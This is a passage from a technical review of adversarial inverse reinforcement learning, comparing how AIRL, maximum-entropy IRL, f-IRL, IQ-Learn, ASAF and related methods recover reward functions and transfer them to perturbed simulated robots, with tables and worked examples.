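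*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried AIRL with TD3, which reuses old data but has no entropy bonus. Returns in the original maze varied greatly over ten seeds, which the paper attributes to vanishing gradients. TD3's deterministic policy also suits AIRL poorly, because AIRL's discriminator needs the probability density of each action. The experiment therefore did not test whether entropy caused SAC's poor transfer.

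### Good policies with poor rewards

The same paper found that SAC improved imitation on four simulated robots, where AIRL with SAC and several policy updates for each discriminator update learned faster and reached higher returns than AIRL with PPO. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains this by claiming that a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so improving the policy must also improve the reward.

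Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly, which casts doubt on that claim. The imitation and transfer tests used different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a policy can copy the expert while optimizing a shaped or temporary reward.

The paper also checked whether transfer depends on when training stops. It took PPO-based rewards from six points between 4 and 5 million steps in the maze, and from six points between 9 and 10 million steps on the ant. New SAC policies did consistently well on all of them. This is evidence against large, fast oscillations in the reward late in training, at least in features that affect the new policy's score. Each check covered only a million steps, so it could have missed a slower cycle, and it began only after the researchers judged that the reward had been learned.

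Arnob reached a more favourable conclusion about learning rewards from old data. His off-policy version of AIRL combined SAC with a gradient penalty and a learned reward for absorbing states, and he tested transfer on the shifted maze and the disabled ant. The ant's disabled joints had a motor gear ratio of 1 instead of 150, which made them about 150 times harder to move. Arnob presents the retraining experiments as evidence that the recovered reward is useful, whereas *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites his study as an example of poor transfer with SAC.

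Arnob compared four versions of the method. Two gave the policy AIRL's usual reward, f − log π, and two gave it the reward term g alone. In each pair, g depended only on the state in one version and on both state and action in the other. Using g alone leaves SAC's entropy bonus as the only one, but it also removes the shaping term from the policy's reward, which can slow learning. Comparing the two pairs is therefore only a partial test of the double bonus.

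The state-only version imitated best, and Arnob used the same configuration for transfer. In Fu and colleagues' results, however, the state-action version usually imitated better. The effect of a state-only reward on imitation therefore probably depends on the training algorithm as well as on the true reward.

Arnob also changed the policy, building it by multiplying together the probabilities from several simpler policies. He argues that an ordinary policy can overfit one task and become difficult to retrain. If the composite policy scores better after transfer, it may be because the policy is easier to train, even if the recovered reward is no more accurate.

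### Perturbed robots and mixed experts

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, tested five simulated robots under milder changes than disabling two legs. They altered body mass, joint range, motor range or surface friction by random amounts, then trained SAC from scratch on rewards recovered from ten demonstrations. The rewards came from AIRL, GAIL and a version of maximum-entropy IRL for large state spaces.

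One suspected reason that learned rewards fail is that they absorb accidental features of the demonstrators. For example, if most experts happen to prefer the left route to a goal, a reward learned from the pooled demonstrations may treat that route as part of the task. A policy trained on this reward may struggle if the route is later blocked.

Their remedy keeps the experts in separate groups. For each group e, it multiplies the reward model's output by a number w and adds the penalty

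λ · (dL_e/dw at w = 1)²

where L_e is the training loss for that group. The penalty is zero when no group's loss would fall if the whole output became slightly larger or smaller. Its purpose is to discourage rewards that fit some experts much better than others.

The first test of the new penalty used a grid small enough to solve exactly. The experts took three different routes between the same start and finish, some far more often than others. Without the new penalty, maximum-entropy IRL overfitted the demonstrations and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights didn't prevent this, but the new penalty produced a reward that took all three routes into account.

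This grid test is especially useful because it shows that a recovered reward can be wrong even without adversarial training. Ovinnikov and colleagues computed the policy for each reward by value iteration instead of training a learner against a discriminator. The likely causes of the error are too few examples of the rarer routes and misspecification, since the method treated several experts with different preferences as one. An adversarial method given the same demonstrations could fail in the same way even if it found its exact solution.

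On the robots, the penalty improved the true return of retrained policies for all three algorithms. The gains were largest on Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid, which have more complex states. The penalty helped AIRL on three of the five robots over a wide range of changes in body mass and did no harm on the other two.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the three best penalty strengths for each robot. The experts were also less diverse than in the grid. The researchers varied them by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies, with probability 0.3 at each step, so the demonstrations differed mainly in their mistakes. The penalty may have worked partly as an ordinary regularizer that made rewards smoother or training more stable. But a penalty on the discriminator's slope did worse, so smoothness alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

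*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead regularizes the policy by adding empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states, to AIRL's training. This is meant to keep the policy from overfitting the demonstrations and so produce a better reward. The paper tests the learned rewards in changed environments. But empowerment changes the objective as well as the course of training, so better transfer wouldn't show that the original AIRL run had failed to reach the solution to its own objective.

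### Which errors each test isolates

The table shows how far each experiment separates the sources of error. The "second run" means training a new policy on the recovered reward.

| Experiment | What changed | Held fixed or removed | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, random environments | Whether the reward depends on actions | Policy optimizer, expert model, difficulty of the second run | Reward class and non-identifiability |
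| Fu and colleagues, maze and ant | Whether the reward depends on actions | Expert and policy optimizer | All four errors, non-identifiability and the second run |
| Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, EPIC distances | How the reward was learned | Second run removed | All four errors and non-identifiability |
| Zhang, Zhou and Zhou | PPO or SAC, in either run | Environments and form of the reward | Optimization error, entropy bonus and use of old data |
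| Arnob | Form of the reward, and the policy's structure | Use of SAC | Approximation and optimization error, and the second run |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, grid | Penalty on the reward | Adversarial training removed | Statistical, approximation and misspecification error |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, robots | Penalty on the reward | Retraining algorithm | All four errors, and how easy each reward is to optimize |

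None of these experiments isolates AIRL's optimization error, but the 16-state environments are small enough for one that would. With deterministic transitions, a maximum-entropy expert and a tabular reward, researchers could compare AIRL with an exact solver, running AIRL first with exact policies and then with PPO or SAC. This would show how much error each policy optimizer adds, without confounding from a second training run.

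## Comparisons with methods that avoid adversarial training

Exact solvers work only in small environments. On larger tasks, the closest substitute is a method that learns from the same demonstrations without alternating minimax updates. If such a method recovers a better reward than AIRL, the difference is evidence about AIRL's optimization error. However, the two methods usually differ in many other ways, which can weaken that evidence.

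### What a comparison can measure

Suppose that AIRL returns r̂ and the other method returns r̃. With r₁ the exact solution and r* the true reward, the triangle inequality gives

d(r̂, r₁) ≥ d(r̂, r*) − d(r̃, r*) − d(r̃, r₁)

AIRL's optimization error is therefore at least the amount by which its total error exceeds the other method's, minus the other method's optimization error.

In the one-state example with 12 choices in 20, an exact method gives a reward of 0.405, while the true reward is 0.847. An AIRL run that stops at 0.1 has a total error of 0.747, compared with 0.442 for the exact method. The difference, 0.305, equals AIRL's optimization error. But a run that overshoots to 1.289 has the same total error as the exact method, 0.442, even though its optimization error is 0.884. The worked examples in this section are the author's own.

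The inequality holds only if both methods share an exact solution, which requires the same demonstrations, the same reward class, and objectives with the same optimum. Both methods also need equally careful tuning, or the result will apply only to one badly tuned implementation. Most published comparisons violate at least one of these conditions, and nearly all report returns instead of reward distances.

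### A discriminator whose optimum is a policy

Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, build a discriminator from two policies. The generator π_G produced the learner's latest episodes, and a second policy π̃ is trainable. For a trajectory τ,

D(τ) = q̃(τ) / (q̃(τ) + q_G(τ))

where q̃ and q_G are the products of the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions in τ. The environment's own probabilities cancel. Whatever the generator does, the best π̃ reproduces the expert's behaviour. The algorithm, ASAF, trains π̃ for a few passes over the data, copies it into the generator and collects new episodes. It needs no reinforcement learning, and its target doesn't move when the learner changes.

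ASAF is closer to behavioural cloning than it looks. Just after the discriminator's policy is copied to the learner, the two policies are identical and the discriminator's output D is 1/2 everywhere. The learner's episodes then contribute nothing to the average gradient, which is exactly half the behavioural cloning gradient. Barde and colleagues argue that ASAF avoids compounding mistakes because it also trains on the learner's episodes, but that benefit can come only from the later steps of each round.

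The ASAF-1 variant judges single steps instead of whole trajectories. It assumes that the learner and expert visit each state equally often, which Barde and colleagues acknowledge does not hold until their visits match. Suppose the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert does, and takes action 1 there with probability 0.5, while the expert takes it with probability 0.7. The best π̃ for that round then takes action 1 with probability 0.78 instead of 0.7.

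At the solution, log π̃ is the expert's soft advantage, the same shaped reward that unrestricted AIRL returns. Barde and colleagues left recovering robust rewards to future work, so their experiments measure only imitation.

### One value function for both players

The method of Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learns a single function Q. Under the maximum-entropy model, Q determines the policy, π = exp(Q − V), and also the reward, r = Q − γE[V(s')]. The minimax problem over policies and rewards becomes a maximization over Q:

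E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

Here s₀ is the starting state and φ is a concave function that sets the penalty on the reward. In most of the experiments, φ(x) = x − x²/4α. The objective is concave in Q when Q is a table, so there is no minimax game that could oscillate.

One can rewrite the last term as the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the expert's own data. With exact averages, the whole objective is then

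E_expert[log π(a|s)] − (1/4α) · E_expert[r(s, a)²]

IQ-Learn is behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward, and this penalty changes the exact solution. In the one-state example with unlimited data, AIRL's exact reward is 0.847, while IQ-Learn's is 0.44 for α = 0.5 and 0.77 for α = 5. The two methods would therefore return different rewards even if both were optimized perfectly, so the gap should not be treated as optimization error.

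With continuous actions, V takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so Garg and colleagues add a separate policy network and alternate its updates with those of Q. The Q updates raise the objective and the policy updates lower it, so training is again a minimax game, although both updates are damped. All the simulated-robot results use this version.

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson introduced in 2020, also replaces the discriminator with a value-like function so that it can learn from stored data. However, its policy is still trained against that function. Garg and colleagues therefore class it as adversarial, and they add that its gradient estimates are biased. Because both methods are adversarial, comparing ValueDICE with GAIL does not show the effect of removing adversarial training.

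### Keeping the reward and solving for the policy

Other methods return to the order of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, in which the policy catches up with the current reward before the reward changes. The algorithm in *f-IRL* learns a reward r_θ(s) that depends only on the state. Its central result is an exact formula for how a divergence L between the expert's and the learner's state visits changes with the reward's weights θ:

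∇L = (1/λT) · Cov(Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t))

The covariance is over the learner's trajectories, which have length T. The entropy weight is λ, and ρ_E and ρ_θ are the state frequencies of the expert and of the optimal policy for r_θ. The decreasing function h depends on the divergence, for example h(u) = −u for the forward KL. Gradient descent raises the reward along trajectories through states that the learner visits less often than the expert does.

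If the one-state choice leads to two different end states and λ = 1, the forward KL version changes the reward difference w in proportion to 0.7 − p, where p is the probability of action 1 under the optimal policy for w. This is the same update as in maximum-entropy IRL, and it stops at w = 0.847. With the reverse KL, the update is p(1 − p)(0.847 − w), which stops at the same value.

When only demonstrations are available, a discriminator still estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ but doesn't serve as the reward. A separate network learns the reward, so the learned reward remains after the learner matches the expert. An overfitted discriminator can still distort the gradient. For example, the estimated ratio is 999 when D = 0.999.

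In practice, f-IRL doesn't fully optimize the policy in each round either. In an experiment with a simulated arm, each round trained the policy for ten episodes and then took two gradient steps on the reward. The adversarial baselines took 60 discriminator steps per round. f-IRL therefore stabilizes the alternating updates by changing the policy quickly and the reward slowly, the same combination that avoids overshooting in the one-state game with entropy.

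In 2022, Zeng and colleagues proved finite-time guarantees for a similar scheme, a form of maximum-likelihood IRL that alternates one policy improvement step with one gradient step on the likelihood of the demonstrations. In the one-state problem, one soft policy improvement step gives the optimal policy for w, so w moves steadily to 0.847 at any learning rate below 4.

BC-IRL (Szot et al., 2023) updates the policy on the current reward, then adjusts the reward so that the updated policy better predicts the expert's actions. Both updates are meant to improve imitation, so they don't oppose each other. But in the one-state problem, if the learner already matches the expert and has no entropy bonus, the best reward is zero, because any other reward would move the policy away from the expert's.

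Successor feature matching (Jain et al., 2024) compares the expected features of the states the learner and expert visit, and updates the policy to close the gap. In the one-state problem, the learner's reward for action 1 is the current gap, 0.7 − p. The undamped game overshoots because it adds up past gaps. Using only the current gap prevents this but makes the reward zero at the solution. A comparison with this method can therefore show that adversarial training imitates badly, but not that it recovers a bad reward.

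### Retraining on the recovered rewards

*f-IRL* makes the most direct comparison of rewards. It recovers rewards from one expert trajectory per robot, then trains new SAC policies from scratch using those rewards. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Not tested | Not tested | −0.03 | Not tested |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
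| f-IRL, average of three divergences | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

AIRL's reward was tested only on HalfCheetah because its policies had failed on the other robots, scoring at most 1% of the expert's return over three seeds. On HalfCheetah, the AIRL policy scored 19% with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low score.

The row for maximum-entropy IRL is more informative than the row for f-IRL, because maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL have the same exact solution when the reward class is unrestricted. The two methods also used the same demonstrations and retraining algorithm. The gap of 0.99 between them on HalfCheetah is therefore good evidence that this AIRL run failed to find a reward that its demonstrations supported.

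This comparison is weaker evidence about AIRL in general. The researchers replaced AIRL's original policy optimizer, TRPO, with SAC, and AIRL with SAC recovered poor rewards in other studies. They report that AIRL did badly "even after tremendous tuning", but the AIRL implementation in the *imitation* library came within 1% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah. That implementation used different demonstrations and settings, and its score is for the policy learned during imitation, not for one retrained on the recovered reward. Still, adversarial training can evidently work well on HalfCheetah.

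*f-IRL* also reports transfer to the disabled ant. New policies trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141.1, compared with 145.5 for the maximum-entropy reward, 130.3 for AIRL's and 315.5 for the true reward. The two non-adversarial methods close only 6% to 8% of the gap between AIRL and the true reward. If these scores are comparable, most of AIRL's shortfall on this task has a cause other than adversarial training, such as the difficulty of learning to crawl on a learned reward.

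The scores in the table may not be comparable. The figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those Fu and colleagues published with TRPO, which suggests that the researchers copied them. The table's GAIL score, −29.9, matches Fu and colleagues' result for the shifted maze, but their GAIL score on the ant was −58.8. A difference of 11 to 15 points between separate programs is weak evidence about the adversarial game.

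Two smaller experiments in the same paper specified the expert's state distribution directly, which removed most of the statistical error. When the target for the simulated arm was one or two normal distributions, the adversarial baselines converged unstably. In a square room with a uniform target, f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both recovered a reward that rises with distance from the starting corner. This is the correct shape, because distant states are harder to reach. The discriminators of GAIL and an f-MAX variant had a different shape, which wouldn't produce uniform visits. This is expected for GAIL, whose discriminator isn't meant to represent a reward.

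Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the rewards IQ-Learn learned on Hopper and the true rewards. If they had first removed shaping, this would correspond to an EPIC distance of 0.07. But the correlation also depends on which episodes are sampled. If they range from an immediate fall to a full run, even a constant reward for each step upright would correlate strongly with the true total reward.

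Garg and colleagues caution that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple transfer. With a modified objective, IQ-Learn can learn a reward from states alone. In a point-mass maze, that reward was high on every side of the goal, so it didn't just encode a direction of travel. However, this evidence is a visualization of a single reward and doesn't measure IQ-Learn against AIRL.

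### The opposite result on perturbed robots

Ovinnikov and colleagues compared AIRL with the same large-scale version of maximum-entropy IRL as in *f-IRL* and found the reverse. The table shows true returns from their tests with altered body masses, averaged over five seeds after a million steps of retraining.

| Reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
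| AIRL | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL with slope penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | −67 | 169 | 3 | −177 | 56 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with slope penalty | −365 | 917 | 1,045 | −335 | 1,001 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

AIRL did better on four of the five robots without a penalty, and on all five with either the slope penalty or the researchers' own penalty for differences between experts. Maximum-entropy IRL yielded 96% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah in the other study but none of it in this one.

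The altered masses and the noise that Ovinnikov and colleagues added to their experts' actions may each explain some of this reversal. A deeper reason is that "maximum-entropy IRL" covers more than one training procedure. With neural networks, it raises the reward on expert data, lowers it on learner data and improves the policy between reward updates, as adversarial methods do. Ovinnikov and colleagues list it among the adversarial algorithms. How adversarial it is depends on how fully the policy adapts before the reward changes again.

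The slope penalty had a much larger effect than the choice between the two methods. On Walker2d and Hopper, it raised the return on AIRL's rewards from almost nothing to roughly the expert's level, even though training was still adversarial. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to learn a good reward, but AIRL failed to do so without the penalty. On Humanoid, the same penalty cut the return by more than half. Returns also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,586 on Walker2d with the penalty. As in the maze experiments with the bottleneck, part of the gain could come from less overfitting rather than better optimization.

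### Imitation scores

Most other comparisons measure only how well the policy imitates. Garg and colleagues report these returns for learning from a single demonstration. DAC is the off-policy variant of GAIL from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

| Robot | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
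| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every robot. On Humanoid, GAIL's return was a small fraction of IQ-Learn's, so one demonstration was evidently enough and GAIL learned little from it. But in their sweep, Orsini and colleagues found adversarial settings that matched the expert on Humanoid with 11 demonstrations, which suggests that tuning or more data can close much of the gap. Even in this table, ValueDICE has no consistent advantage over GAIL, since it scores lower on Walker and Ant.

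Barde and colleagues controlled the tuning more carefully in the ASAF experiments. On every task except the simulated robots, they tuned each algorithm with a random search of equal size, then retrained it with the best settings on ten seeds. On simple control tasks with ten demonstrations, they trained for twice as long as in the search to reveal any late instability. ASAF reached the expert's level and stayed there, while GAIL and AIRL occasionally lost performance they had gained.

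The methods were also tested in Pommerman, a game in which players try to eliminate each other with bombs. With 150 demonstrations, all three versions of ASAF beat GAIL and AIRL, and so did behavioural cloning. The demonstrations were therefore informative enough for a method that uses neither adversarial training nor reinforcement learning. This suggests that training failed in GAIL and AIRL, but it doesn't show whether the discriminator or the policy optimizer caused the failure, because ASAF and cloning remove both the changing reward and the reinforcement-learning step.

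On the robot tasks, Barde and colleagues compared ASAF with GAIL but not AIRL. GAIL's performance remained inconsistent across tasks, even with extensive tuning and a gradient penalty. Full-trajectory ASAF also performed poorly because episodes were long or varied greatly in length. Only the versions of ASAF that split episodes into shorter pieces did well.

### Instability without a discriminator

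SQIL, another method in the same experiments, was unstable even though it doesn't use adversarial training. It gives a fixed reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step of the learner, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on equal amounts of both. Once the learner matches the expert, identical behaviour receives 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average reward is 1/2 everywhere, much like the output of a converged GAIL discriminator. Barde and colleagues found that SQIL lost performance late in training, especially with continuous actions, and that the problem was worst on the simulated robots.

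IQ-Learn also needed some stabilizing. Garg and colleagues found that estimating V only at starting states led to overfitting, so they estimated it across stored data. Slowly updated copies of the value network helped on the robot tasks. A version based on the Wasserstein distance was harder to stabilize on complex tasks, and one based on the KL divergence did worse than the others in a lunar-lander game over ten seeds.

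f-IRL had the opposite difficulty. When the learner was far from the expert, its exact gradient contained little information and learning was slow. The researchers therefore mixed expert trajectories into the estimate, which biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the results of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better. It doesn't run the comparison itself but cites two 2024 papers, one of them the work on successor feature matching. It also objects that ValueDICE and IQ-Learn adapt poorly to demonstrations without actions. This is less convincing for IQ-Learn, which has a state-only objective that needs no expert actions.

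### How much optimization error the comparisons support

Maximum-entropy IRL is the fairest comparison for AIRL because the two can have the same exact solution. The table gives the return on each recovered reward as a share of the expert's return, except for the disabled ant, where it is a share of the return on the true reward. A positive difference means maximum-entropy IRL did better.

| Source and task | AIRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Difference |
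|---|---|---|---|
| *f-IRL*, HalfCheetah | −0.03 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| *f-IRL*, disabled ant | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, Walker2d | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, Hopper | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, Ant | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues, Humanoid | 0.93 | 0.01 | −0.92 |

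These differences reflect the failures of both methods. They don't estimate AIRL's optimization error, because an optimization error can't be negative. The large negative values suggest that maximum-entropy training failed at least as badly as AIRL on those tasks.

For AIRL, the evidence supports a large optimization error in one implementation on HalfCheetah, where it eliminated nearly all of the return. Ovinnikov and colleagues' results on Walker2d and Hopper suggest a similarly large loss, but part of it may be statistical. On the disabled ant, the comparison supports an effect of about 5% of the return on the true reward, which is too small to distinguish from differences between programs. None of these figures can be converted into a reward distance, because the size of an error in the reward does not determine how much it harms the policy.

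A cleaner comparison would use one implementation of maximum-entropy IRL, keep the data, objective and reward class fixed, and vary only the number of policy steps between reward updates, from one to as many as the policy needs to converge. Any loss of accuracy with fewer steps would then be due to updating the reward before the policy has converged.
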